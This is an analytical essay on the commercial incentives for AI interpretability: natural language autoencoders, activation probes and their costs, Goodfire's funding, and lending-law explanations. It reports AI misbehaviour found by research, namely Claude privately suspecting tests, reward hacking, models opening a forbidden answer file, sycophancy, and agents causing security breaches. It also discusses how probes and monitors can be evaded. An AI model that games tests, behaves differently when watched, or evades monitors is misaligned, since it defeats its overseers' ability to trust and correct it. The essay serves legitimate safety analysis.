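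These figures cover all research and advanced engineering staff, so we can't tell from them whether the interpretability team grew or shrank. It is also unclear whether a reorganisation that Google planned for early September 2026 involved its interpretability team. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports that Google was moving a responsibility team of roughly 90 people out of DeepMind and into the part of the company that handles lobbying and public policy. Some employees feared that the team would become less independent and less able to identify risks in new models. The move is a reason to worry about how Google will use safety findings, but the article does not describe the team as the interpretability team.

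### Anthropic's goal for 2027

Anthropic has made the most ambitious public commitment to interpretability. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. Anthropic had also said in March 2025 that it would spend part of its new funding on interpretability research.

It did not say how much. Zeki's figures and the announcements by OpenAI and Anthropic don't give a headcount or budget for interpretability alone, so outsiders can't tell from them whether any of the three companies is spending a larger or smaller share on it than before. They have to judge Anthropic mainly by what its researchers produce and how the company uses their work.

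The main recent product is the natural language autoencoder, a tool that translates activations into ordinary language. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* introduced it in May 2026. The tool writes a few short paragraphs that anyone can read, whereas trained researchers have to interpret the features that a sparse autoencoder finds.

It has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation (the list of numbers at one layer for one word) and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the original numbers. If the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals, the description must have contained much of the information in them.

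For an activation h and a description z, the error is the squared distance between h and the reconstruction R(z). Training lowers its average:

L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L/V

V is the error from ignoring the description and always guessing the average activation. An FVE of 0 means the description was no help, and an FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction. At 0.7, the error is 30 per cent of V.

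This formula doesn't require the description to make sense to a person, so the two parts could in principle develop a code that only the reconstructor can decode. To discourage this, the researchers first trained both parts on another Claude model's summaries of ordinary text, which brought the FVE to about 0.3 to 0.4. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the verbalizer for descriptions that led to better reconstructions and penalize it for straying too far from its starting behaviour. The finished tools reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

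The researchers also tested whether the descriptions relate to what the model does next. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". The description showed that the model was already planning to end the next line with "rabbit". They replaced the references to rabbits with mice, ran both versions of the description through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activations. The change worked about half the time, most often producing a line that ended in "mouse" or "house". So the descriptions capture, imperfectly, something that influences the output.

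### What the audits found

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to examine Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before deploying them. An early version of Opus 4.6, for example, answered an English message in Russian. The autoencoders' descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. The message mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed this to champagne. They then searched the training data and found prompts that had been translated into English while their answers remained in the original language.

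More worryingly, Claude sometimes seemed to suspect that it was being tested. In a safety test of whether it would take destructive actions while writing code, such as deleting important files, the descriptions showed signs of this suspicion 16 per cent of the time, although Claude never said so. The figure was 26 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of coding problems, and below 1 per cent in real conversations from users who had agreed to share their data.

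Nobody can check these percentages against what the model really believes. But the difference between tests and real use is what one would expect if the tool were working, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the signs became less common when they made the tests more realistic. Anthropic is under pressure to advertise safe models and had some reason to keep this finding quiet, since it casts doubt on the company's own safety tests. It published the finding and released the code, along with working versions of the tool for several open models.

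The audits therefore show that Anthropic funds, publishes and uses interpretability research, but not how it would respond to finding a problem that was expensive to fix. Finding faulty training data helps a company improve its product, and Anthropic's announcement doesn't describe any release that the tool's findings delayed or stopped.

### How close is the 2027 goal?

Amodei's goal does not define "reliably" or "most". The closest thing to a measurement is an auditing game in which researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motivation. The motivation led to dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips. An auditor had to identify the motivation without seeing the training data that produced it.

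The auditor was trying to find a problem deliberately planted in a model. It succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time with a natural language autoencoder and less than 3 per cent of the time without one, even with other interpretability tools. The autoencoder improved the success rate at least fourfold, but the auditor still failed in most attempts.

The game was harder than some real audits because a developer can inspect its own training data, and auditors in earlier versions had won by tracing the odd behaviour to that data. A developer can also repeat an investigation. If each attempt had an independent 13 per cent chance of success, ten attempts would have about a 75 per cent chance (1 − 0.87¹⁰) of finding the cause at least once. Real attempts would probably fail for similar reasons, so repeating them would help less. The auditors would also have to recognise the right answer among the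 wrong ones.

The tool is known to sometimes invent details in its descriptions, such as a phrase about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. An auditor can catch such an error by reading the original text, but can't check an invented claim about the model's reasoning that way. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* also objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given description. Anthropic's researchers look for themes that recur in the descriptions and try to confirm them by other means, so the tool is better suited to suggesting hypotheses than to certifying that a model is safe.

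The tool is also expensive to run, because it generates hundreds of tokens for every activation it reads. If each description takes 300 tokens, describing the activation at every token of a 50,000-token transcript means generating 15 million tokens. Anthropic considers it impractical to use the tool on whole transcripts or for large-scale monitoring during training.

Anthropic has made real progress since 2025, but it is still far from detecting most problems reliably. Reaching that goal on time would require much faster improvement than the published evidence shows. The obstacles in that evidence are mainly technical, and nothing in it suggests that Anthropic has cut the research to save money.

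### When rivals do not make the same commitment

Anthropic's other safety commitments suggest how competition might affect its commitment to interpretability. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards it intends to have as its models become more capable. A revision that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped the policy's pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

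The old pledge committed Anthropic to pausing however much profit it lost to rivals (L in the decision rule). Under the new policy, its willingness to pause depends on a lead large enough to keep L small. The theory of racing predicts this behaviour, which here comes from a company that presents itself as unusually careful about safety.

The revision concerned pauses, and Anthropic's interpretability research continued with the natural language autoencoders that May. The research costs salaries and computing time but doesn't make Claude slower or less capable for customers, so Anthropic can pay for it without falling behind a rival. A finding that required a long delay would be much more expensive. If an audit revealed a serious fault that would take six months to fix, and a competitor was close behind, Anthropic would have to choose between delaying the release and going ahead despite the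 fault, and the old pledge would no longer bind it.

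## What is interpretability worth to developers and their customers?

A company that earned more by understanding its models would keep studying them even if no law or promise required it. Amodei made the commercial case for interpretability in April 2025, in the same essay in which he set out Anthropic's goal for 2027. He wrote that Anthropic would try to use interpretability to create "a unique advantage", especially in industries where customers highly value explanations. He added that competitors who didn't want this to happen should invest in interpretability too.

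Amodei starts by observing that banks and operators of safety-critical systems often avoid AI because nobody can set firm limits on how a model will behave, and a few mistakes could do great harm. Sometimes the law is also an obstacle. In mortgage assessment, for example, a lender has to be able to explain its decision.

If he is right, the company's private gain from readability (G in the decision rule) could grow large enough to outweigh what the company loses to less careful rivals. However, his commercial argument leaves out the best-documented gain so far, which is that interpretability makes models cheaper to monitor.

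### Why a probe costs so little

A language model performs roughly two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each weight it uses on each token. A model that uses 100 billion weights therefore needs about 200 billion operations per token. Suppose its developer wants to check every request for signs of a planned cyberattack. Using a second model with 25 billion weights to read the same text would add 50 billion operations per token, or 25 per cent. A simple probe that reads 10,000 of the main model's activations would add 20,000 operations, one ten-millionth of the original work, because the main model has already computed those activations.

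Published estimates also suggest that probes are much less expensive to run than separate language models. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, reports that using the small model Claude 3.5 Haiku as a safety filter for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet raises running costs by about 25 per cent. It puts the increase from a probe at about 0.1 per cent, but calls that figure illustrative because the true one depends on design details that Anthropic keeps secret. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, by McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), tested probes for detecting conversations that might lead to significant harm. The probes did about as well as medium-sized language models and used roughly a millionth of the computing power.

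If a developer spends $100 million a year running its model, a filter that adds 25 per cent to that bill costs $25 million, and a probe that adds 0.1 per cent costs $100,000. The probe saves money only if the developer would otherwise have paid for the filter. A developer that would have monitored nothing spends an extra $100,000 on the probe, so it needs a reason other than savings to run it.

A cheap probe is also useless if it misses what it is looking for. The simplest design averages its scores over a whole prompt, so a long prompt can hide a short dangerous passage. If ten tokens out of 1,000 score 1 and the rest score 0, the average is only 0.01. Cunningham and colleagues therefore used a running average that gives half its weight to the newest token:

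E(t) = 0.5 × s(t) + 0.5 × E(t − 1)

Here s(t) is the score of token t, and the probe's output is the highest value E reaches. If the ten dangerous tokens are consecutive, E reaches 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.999, however long the rest of the prompt is.

On prompts that sought help with biological weapons, this probe did better than a separate classifier that cost 2 per cent as much as the main model, and worse than one that cost 9 per cent. A developer that wants more accuracy can put the probe in front of an expensive monitor and send on only the prompts the probe finds suspicious. The cost per harmless prompt is then

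C = c₁ + f × c₂

where c₁ is the cost of the probe, c₂ the cost of the expensive monitor, and f the share of harmless prompts that the probe sends on. If the monitor costs as much as the main model and the probe sends on 5 per cent, the total is 0.1 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.1 per cent of the cost of running the main model, instead of 100 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues found that such combinations could cut the cost of monitoring more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy. They did not test the probes against attackers who knew about them, and an attacker who can fool the probe never meets the better monitor behind it.

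### The price of false alarms

A commercial test in October 2026 produced a much smaller saving than these ratios. Goodfire ran it with Baseten, a company that hosts AI models for other businesses, on 1,500 sessions of the open-weight model Kimi K3. Monitoring the sessions with probes cost $51, against $233 for a language model that checked each step. The probes caught 94 per cent of the bad sessions and wrongly flagged 8.7 per cent of the safe ones. These are Goodfire's figures for its own product, and results from a customer or an independent tester would be more convincing.

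The probes cost 3.4 cents a session, 78 per cent less than the language model's 15.5 cents. That saving is worthwhile but far smaller than a factor of a million. Counting only a probe's operations leaves out the work of collecting, moving and storing the activations. The standard software for running large models doesn't export activations, so Goodfire's engineers had to extend it, as the company's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes. Checking old transcripts also means paying to run the model over them again, since the original activations are gone.

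Whether 8.7 per cent is a tolerable rate of false alarms depends on how common bad sessions are. The share of alarms that are correct is

(p × 0.94) / (p × 0.94 + (1 − p) × 0.087)

where p is the share of sessions that are bad. For 10,000 sessions, this gives:

| Share of sessions that are bad | Bad sessions caught | Bad sessions missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
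| 1% | 94 | 6 | 861 | 10% |
| 10% | 940 | 60 | 783 | 55% |
| 50% | 4,700 | 300 | 435 | 92% |

At 1 per cent, nine alarms in ten are false. If a person spends $5 worth of time on each of the 955 alarms, the review costs about $4,800, on top of $340 for the probes. The total is more than three times the $1,550 it would cost to have a language model check every session. If a language model reviews only the alarms, at 15.5 cents a session, the review costs about $150 and the total is $490, so the customer keeps most of the saving from using probes.

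The last row of the table is closer to conditions during training. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) studies reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating on a task instead of doing it. Across three leading open-weight models and three common tests of AI agents, Goodfire counted reward hacking in 50 to 96 per cent of attempts. Its definition is broad and includes cases where a model recalls a published solution from memory after being told to solve the problem itself. But if cheating is anywhere near that common, most of a probe's alarms will be correct, and a developer can act on them without much checking.

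The researchers built these probes by comparing a model's activations on simple examples of cheating and honest code. The difference gave them a pattern of activations associated with cheating. They then searched ordinary internet text for the passages that activated this pattern most strongly. One was about computer makers who design machines to do well on speed tests rather than in normal use, which suggests that the probe detects something more general than a style of code. Goodfire also says its probes caught cheating that a language model missed when reading the chain of thought.

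A developer could use such alarms to stop a training run while the model is cheating, or to find and fix tasks that can't be completed honestly. Suppose a tenth of the tasks in a $50 million training run can be passed only by cheating. The developer is spending about $5 million on training that makes its product worse, and would pay a few hundred thousand dollars to find those tasks even if it didn't care about safety.

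### Probes in the laboratories' own products

Companies that run probes on their paying customers' requests would lose business if a probe worked badly, so their decisions are better evidence of value than a vendor's test. Google's use of probes in Gemini is the clearest example. When Kramár and colleagues chose the score at which their probes would flag a request, they gave the most weight to avoiding false alarms. False alarms are hard to avoid in cybersecurity, where a request to attack a system looks much like a request to defend one.

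Their best combination of probe and language model needed the language model for only about 8 per cent of requests. They redesigned the probe instead of training it on very long prompts, which would have cost more than ten times as much for similar results. These choices suggest that the team expected to run the tool at scale on a budget. Anthropic also uses probes to flag potential trouble before an answer reaches the user, according to Booth's November 2026 TIME article, *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*.

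Neither company has published how much it saves by using probes. Still, their use shows that at least one form of interpretability can survive commercial pressure, because it does work the companies already need for less money than the alternative.

The market for interpretability is narrower outside the laboratories. Businesses that rent a closed model can't read its activations, but they can ask another language model to check its output, which takes no training data and only a few sentences of instruction. Probes suit developers and businesses that run open-weight models. For example, working with Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, Goodfire trained probes on the open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B to detect personal data in text.

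### Better models

Interpretability could also earn money by improving the product. For example, customers dislike answers in the wrong language, and in one audit Anthropic traced Claude's unexpected Russian to badly translated training data. But engineers might have found the same data by searching for mismatched languages, and Anthropic didn't report how long that would have taken.

A more recent experiment does have a baseline. On 5 November 2026, Goodfire presented a method that uses probes during training to reward models partly for how they reach an answer. In one test described by Booth, the researchers gave models mathematics puzzles and a file containing the answers, and told them not to open it. Under ordinary training, which rewards only correct answers, the models learned to look in the file almost every time. The new method added a penalty when a probe detected cheating, and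 Goodfire says this kind of training sharply reduces the tendency to cheat. In early tests, the method could also make models less inclined to flatter users, and discourage models that read medical images from relying on misleading clues.

A hospital would pay for that last improvement if it proved reliable. An image model that has learned to recognise the scanner used for the sickest patients will do well in the hospital that supplied its training data and badly elsewhere. Goodfire has so far tried the method only on models about one three-hundredth the size of frontier systems. Thomas Fel, who co-wrote the paper, expects the signals to be easier to read in larger models, but this is unproven.

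Such training could also make the tool useless as a monitor. The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview with two of Goodfire's founders, discusses an earlier version of the idea, which used a probe for hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) both to steer the model as it answered and to reward it in training. Critics worry that a model trained this way will learn to avoid setting off the probe while continuing to make things up. The founders accept the concern and say that "paranoia is a way of life" in this work. A business could end up with a model that scores better on the probe without hallucinating less, and lose its means of detecting the problem. A second probe that played no part in training would give some protection for a small extra running cost.

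### Scientific discovery

Some AI models predict things that scientists cannot yet explain. A model trained on DNA may predict which changes to a gene are harmful without anyone knowing which patterns it uses. Amodei points out that the patterns in such models often give no biological insight because people can't understand them. If researchers could extract a pattern and explain it, they would have a new hypothesis to test in the laboratory.

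Goodfire has worked with the Arc Institute, a research organisation that built Evo 2, a model of DNA. Patrick Hsu, who co-founded the institute, said Goodfire's tools had let his team extract "novel biological concepts" that were speeding up its research. His statement appeared in Goodfire's funding announcement, as reported in SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025). It is a partner's testimonial and includes no measure of how much faster the research went.

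Goodfire's most striking scientific claim is that it identified a new class of biomarkers, measurable signs that could help detect Alzheimer's disease. It says it found them by studying the inside of a model built by the start-up Prima Mente. The model uses epigenetic data, which records chemical changes that affect how genes work without altering the DNA sequence. SVDaily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026) reports that the company calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model (a large model, trained on broad data, that others can adapt).

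The announcement doesn't compare the biomarkers with any baseline. To judge what they are worth, a buyer would want to know how well they identify new patients compared with existing tests. To judge what interpretability contributed, the buyer would also want to know whether a good statistician would have found them in the same data without the model's activations. A company could test this fairly cheaply by giving the data to two teams and the activations to only one.

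Even a confirmed discovery would give only limited support to interpretability at frontier developers, because the money would go mainly to whoever sold the test or the drug. The models involved are specialised and not the ones that answer customers or write code, so a company could profit from studying them without making its main product interpretable. The wider field would benefit through people and tools. A start-up that pays its researchers from biology contracts can keep improving methods that also work on language models.

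### Goodfire's money

Investors have put $207 million into Goodfire in three rounds:

| Round | Amount | Lead investor |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | $7 million | Lightspeed Venture Partners |
| April 2025 | $50 million | Menlo Ventures |
| February 2026 | $150 million | B Capital |

The first round paid for a product that would let developers debug and edit their models, and reduce expensive retraining, according to Business Wire's *Goodfire Raises $7M to Break Open the Black Box of Generative AI Models*. Anthropic joined the second, and Amodei said at the time that mechanistic interpretability was "among the best bets" for making networks understandable and steerable. The third valued the company at $1.25 billion and brought in the investment arm of the software company Salesforce and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. (The headline of SVDaily's report gives $125 million,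 but its text gives $150 million.)

Customers buy a product because they think it is worth the price now, while investors pay for a share of profits that may arrive years later. Investors can make money even if most of the companies they back fail, as long as a few do very well. Suppose an investor thinks Goodfire has a 10 per cent chance of being worth $20 billion one day and will otherwise be worth nothing. Its expected value is then $2 billion, so $1.25 billion looks like a good price even though the investor thinks the company will probably fail.

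Anthropic's share of the second round was also small, at $1 million or 2 per cent, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese report that draws on The Information. It was Anthropic's first direct investment in another start-up, so it had some value as an endorsement, but it is a weak measure of what Anthropic would pay for interpretability compared with the salaries of its own researchers.

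Goodfire's revenue is not public. Its named partners include the Arc Institute, Prima Mente, Rakuten and the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, but they may pay a lot or nothing. Goodfire's *Customer Stories* lists two main uses: designing and monitoring models, and making scientific discoveries.

Goodfire's first product, Ember, came out in December 2024 and let users adjust a model's features directly, according to Contrary Research, which profiles start-ups for investors. By September 2026, Goodfire was selling a platform called Silico, with versions for language models, life sciences, and robotics and vision. Young companies often change course, but the breadth of this range suggests that Goodfire is still finding out which customers will pay most. Selling a way to steer chatbots by their features seems not to have been enough on its own.

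The best evidence that a developer would pay heavily for interpretability comes from OpenAI. In November 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders had spoken with Goodfire several times that summer, while staff were trying to understand why OpenAI's models had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. IT之家 adds that a senior OpenAI executive proposed either buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, over four times its February valuation, or working with it on some other commercial basis.

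The two companies did not agree on a sale. Goodfire's managers thought the company could be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several developers. On 17 November, OpenAI instead announced a partnership that places Goodfire researchers inside OpenAI, with access to internal signals from its models during training. Their task is to find out why a model behaved as it did, which Goodfire calls model forensics.

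A proposal to buy is weaker evidence of value than a payment, and part of the price may have been for the team or for keeping it away from rivals. The timing is still informative, because OpenAI became interested in buying after its agents had attacked another company. Such an accident increases the developer's private gain from interpretability, because the developer now bears some of the harm from not understanding its own models and expects to bear more if it happens again. Developers that have had no such accident may value the same tools much less.

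### Do lenders need to look inside the model?

Amodei's mortgage example suggests a steadier source of demand, since banks refuse applications every day. That demand depends on whether interpretability provides the kind of explanation the law requires.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the rule that implements it, require a lender that turns down an applicant to notify them within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The lender must give the specific, principal reasons for the refusal or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. It can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet its internal standards.

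A notice might therefore list high debts and a short time in the current job. The official commentary on Regulation B says that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, and that the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against them. Under the commentary, a lender using a conventional scoring system may report the factors on which the refused applicant's points fell furthest below the average for applicants who only just passed.

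A lender with an opaque model can do something similar without looking inside. Suppose the model scores an applicant at 580 and the bank requires 620. The bank runs the model again with one item changed to the value of a typical successful applicant:

| Item changed | New score | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Debts | 630 | 50 |
| Time in current job | 600 | 20 |
| Savings | 585 | 5 |

The bank reports debts and time in the job. It has run the model four times and read no activations.

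European law requires somewhat more. The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess a person's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. Developers must design high-risk systems so that the businesses using them can interpret the output and use it properly. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system significantly harms them. The business that made the decision must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

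That wording doesn't require anyone to trace a circuit. In February 2025, the EU's highest court ruled on a similar right under data protection law, in a case about a woman who was refused a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit score. The court held that giving her a complicated formula would not be enough, because she could not understand it, but that it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. The bank in the example could read that from its table.

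Amodei's claim that opacity is a legal barrier is partly right. A lender that can give no reasons for its decisions can't lawfully rely on its model in the United States, and would face similar trouble in Europe. But a lender can often get acceptable reasons without seeing inside the model, and it may also avoid the problem by using a simpler one. Mortgage applications are largely tables of numbers, and Rudin found that readable models often match opaque ones on such data. A bank could have a language model read payslips and fill in the table, then let an ordinary scorecard make the decision.

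The case for interpretability is stronger where these methods give the wrong answer. An American notice must give the reasons that actually led to the refusal, and changing one item at a time can miss them. If the model rejects people only when they have both high debts and a short time in the job, fixing either one gets the application approved. Both then look decisive, and the bank may not notice that neither would have led to a refusal alone. The problem is worse when a language model decides from letters and other free text, because there is no short list of items to change. The bank can ask the model for its reasons, but the answer may have nothing to do with how it decided. A bank that wanted to use a language model this way would have good reason to pay for tools that check the stated reasons against the model's activations.

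Those tools would have to be reliable, however. The natural language autoencoders in Anthropic's audits sometimes invent details, and a lender that sent an applicant an invented reason would break the rule it was trying to obey. For the same reason, interpretability doesn't yet meet the other need Amodei identified, for firm limits on the mistakes a model can make. A bank couldn't use an explanation of one refused mortgage to predict the model's decisions on other applications.

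### Will customers pay more for a model they can understand?

Many businesses have a problem that interpretability might solve. Business Wire's announcement of Goodfire's first funding round cites a 2024 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, in which 44 per cent of business leaders had experienced at least one negative consequence of unintended model behaviour. Such a survey shows that customers suffer from unreliable models, but not what they would give up for more reliable ones. A manager who complains about errors may still choose the cheaper supplier, or decide that having an employee check the output is enough.

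A rational customer would decide how much to pay for interpretability based on the loss it would prevent and how far they believe the seller. A business might lose $200,000 a year to faults that the coding assistant from earlier examples hid by misreporting its tests. If a more readable version would prevent half of that loss, it is worth up to $100,000 more a year. A customer who thinks the claim has only a 30 per cent chance of being true will pay at most $30,000 more. Better evidence would raise the price without any change in the product, which is one reason for a vendor to publish its false alarm rates and let outsiders check them.

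Some people make the broader claim that a reputation for safety wins business customers, even those who never use an interpretability tool themselves. This is plausible because a company that puts an AI agent in charge of its code or its customers' data has a lot to lose. Amodei hoped that requiring developers to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models, would let outsiders see who was behaving more responsibly and lead to a "race to the top".

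A developer with a careful image may succeed because it has the best model for the job, so its success doesn't show that business customers value safety. A better test would use a change in reputation unrelated to the product's quality. OpenAI's security breaches in the summer of 2026 come close. If safety matters to business customers, OpenAI should have lost more of them in the following months than would be expected from its prices and test scores, with the largest losses among customers with sensitive data. Astra's release that September complicates the comparison, because a stronger model would have drawn customers back at about the same time.

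Buyers may also reward safety but not interpretability. A bank that asks whether a supplier is safe probably wants to know where its data goes, how often the service fails and who pays if something goes wrong. A developer can answer these questions with contracts, insurance and ordinary testing, without spending money on finding out how its model works.

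## Does commercial value protect the findings that matter for safety?

A developer can make money from interpretability and still have no commercial use for evidence that its next model is dangerous. This worry rests on a selection argument with two premises:

1. Companies keep the interpretability research that pays and drop the rest.
2. The research that pays overlaps only partly with the research that would reveal serious danger.

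If both are true, interpretability can do well as a business while the findings that matter most for safety go unused, or nobody looks for them.

How much safety is lost depends on how closely a project's commercial value tracks its safety value. Suppose a company scores every possible project on both, each set of scores follows a bell curve, and the correlation between them is r. If the company funds the tenth of projects with the highest commercial scores, those projects will average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean commercially and r × 1.75 above it on safety. The company would then get 30 per cent of the safety improvement it would have had by choosing for safety if r is 0.3, and 90 per cent if r is 0.9. Nobody has measured r, and companies may not choose projects this way.

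### Do companies keep only what pays?

*A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy*, a short forum post, compares interpretability research to the space race, which took 4.4 per cent of the American federal budget at its peak. The post explains this spending by noting that landing a rocket on a chosen part of the moon takes much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city. It suggests that AI companies have a similar reason to like interpretability, because researchers who can see inside a network can notice where it works inefficiently and improve it. People who believe they are making AI safe may then be building tools that mainly make it more powerful.

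The historical case is weaker than the post implies. Commenters pointed out that less than half of the Apollo budget went to launch vehicles, and that NASA tended to adapt existing military rockets rather than the military adapting NASA's. One thought the main motive was to impress neutral countries.

Other commenters doubted the claim about AI. One argued that nobody had yet used interpretability to make a major performance advance that would not have happened anyway. This commenter thought researchers like the field because it offers well-defined projects and quick feedback, and that companies' choices depend heavily on what appeals to research leaders and who is free to do the work. Another thought the main commercial incentive was training, since interpretability teaches skills that transfer to well-paid engineering jobs. Others replied that this may explain why young researchers choose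 the field, but doubted that Anthropic or Google DeepMind funds it to supply engineers to other teams. The commenters know the field, but they were guessing, and none of them cited a budget.

If companies fund interpretability partly out of taste and to recruit engineers, they don't keep only the work that pays directly. But these motives protect safety findings poorly, because they can keep research funded and published without getting anybody to use it. A company that funds interpretability to attract talented engineers benefits when the paper comes out, whether or not the release team reads it.

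*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) offers some evidence that business incentives increasingly shape research priorities at the leading AI companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have far more citations for work on safety and reliability than any major American university the paper tracks. If all three dropped a line of research, universities might struggle to replace it.

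### Which safety research do companies have reason to do?

The most detailed map of these incentives comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, sorted 80 papers that the same three companies published between January 2022 and July 2024. They then asked how each kind of research would affect a company's reputation, its dealings with regulators and the usefulness of its products. Five of their eleven areas show the range:

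| Research area | Papers | Reason to pursue it | Reason to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | 31 | Makes chatbots more helpful | Some methods need years of work |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | Attracts technical staff and may lead to better models | Could bring forward burdensome regulation |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Regulators increasingly ask for them | A failed test can harm the company's reputation |
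| Safety by design | 2 | Little benefit in the near term | Safer designs may be less capable |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | Little benefit to products | Could invite regulation and legal liability |

Regulation gives companies mixed incentives on interpretability. A law can't sensibly require developers to prove something about a model's internal workings until somebody knows how to prove it. A company may therefore worry that progress in interpretability will make such a law possible. But if it expects the law anyway, being ahead in interpretability would give it an advantage over its rivals.

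Model organisms are simple AI systems that researchers build to have a dangerous trait, such as deceptiveness, in order to study it. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to neglect this work, along with research on safety by design and on the risks of AI systems interacting. A convincing demonstration of deception could alarm the public and strengthen the case for regulation. It could also make a court more likely to find the company negligent after an accident, because the company knew what might go wrong.

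That forecast has been only partly right. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since tested whether auditors can find hidden goals implanted in models. The mapping also found no papers on controlling AI systems that might be working against their developers, but *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists one Google DeepMind team for loss of control and another for interpretability. Companies do at least some safety research that has no obvious commercial return and could embarrass them.

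One reason may be that the incentive depends on what a company expects to find. A company that thinks deceptive models will be hard to create has a reason to try, because failing would be reassuring evidence and would weaken the case for regulation. The mapping also leaves out unpublished work and, deliberately, the values of the people who run the companies. Its account of incentives is based on reasoning about what companies would want, and its paper counts don't measure how much money or computing power each area received.

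### Welcome and unwelcome findings

Some interpretability tools are useful for both profit and safety. A probe that reveals which training tasks reward cheating helps a company improve its coding assistant, and the same probe may detect deception in more dangerous settings. The company would keep the probe for its commercial value alone, so it would remain available for safety work.

Now suppose an audit finds that the next version of the assistant behaves well only when it suspects a test. No customer has noticed. Fixing the fault would delay the release by 17 weeks and, at $2 million a week, cost the company $34 million in lost profit. Releasing the faulty version would cause $200 million of expected harm, but the company would bear only 10 per cent of that, or $20 million. It therefore releases the model, although the delay would have prevented far more harm than it cost.

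Liability for known faults can change that decision, but it can also discourage the audit. In this invented case, suppose a court would make the company pay 30 per cent of the harm, or $60 million, if it had known about the fault, and 10 per cent if it had not. A company that has found the fault will now delay, because delay costs $34 million, less than the $60 million it would otherwise owe. But a company that never looks expects to pay only $20 million if the fault exists. Looking for the fault therefore makes the company worse off, however likely the fault is.

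If the company had to pay 30 per cent whether or not it knew about the fault, finding it would save the company $26 million. A $500,000 audit that was certain to find any such fault would then be worth buying if the chance of a fault was above about 2 per cent.

Companies do sometimes look for findings that matter for safety, as Anthropic did when it audited Claude, but it is harder to find a case in which such a finding stopped a release. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* recalls that OpenAI released a sycophantic version of ChatGPT, one that flattered its users, after expert testers had said its behaviour felt "off". Goodfire thinks better tools might have let OpenAI trace this vague impression to a specific change in the model before release. This is plausible, and a precise diagnosis is harder to dismiss than a feeling. But Goodfire sells such tools and so has an interest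 in making this claim, and delaying a release would cost a company just as much with a diagnosis as without one.

The overlap between profit and safety is probably smallest for dangers that have not yet hurt anyone. A team can measure improvement in an assistant that lies about its tests, because the lies annoy customers every day, but it has almost nothing to count when a model would misbehave only in rare circumstances. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that "metrics decide which research lines continue", which puts research on rare dangers at a disadvantage even if nobody intends it. The overlap can grow quickly after an accident, as it did when OpenAI sought Goodfire's help following its agents' security breaches, but findings made then come too late to prevent the first accident.

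### From induction heads to new architectures

Interpretability can also have commercial value by producing ideas for better models. A capability spillover is a gain in model performance from safety research. The clearest documented case begins with induction heads, parts of a transformer that Anthropic researchers had studied. If "Mrs Dalloway" appeared earlier in a text and "Mrs" appears again, an induction head uses the earlier occurrence to raise the probability of "Dalloway". The researchers argued that this mechanism accounts for most of a transformer's in-context learning, its ability to pick up a pattern from the prompt.

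Transformers use a mechanism called attention, which compares every token with every earlier one. The computation this takes grows with the square of the text's length, so a text ten times as long needs about a hundred times as much. State space models avoid this by keeping a running summary of the earlier text, but they had been worse at language.

To find out why, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used two small tasks based on the work on induction heads. In one, the model reads 30 tokens and has to recall which token followed a special marker. In the other, it reads pairs such as "a 2, c 4, b 3" and has to give the right number when it sees a letter again. These are the percentages that two-layer models got right:

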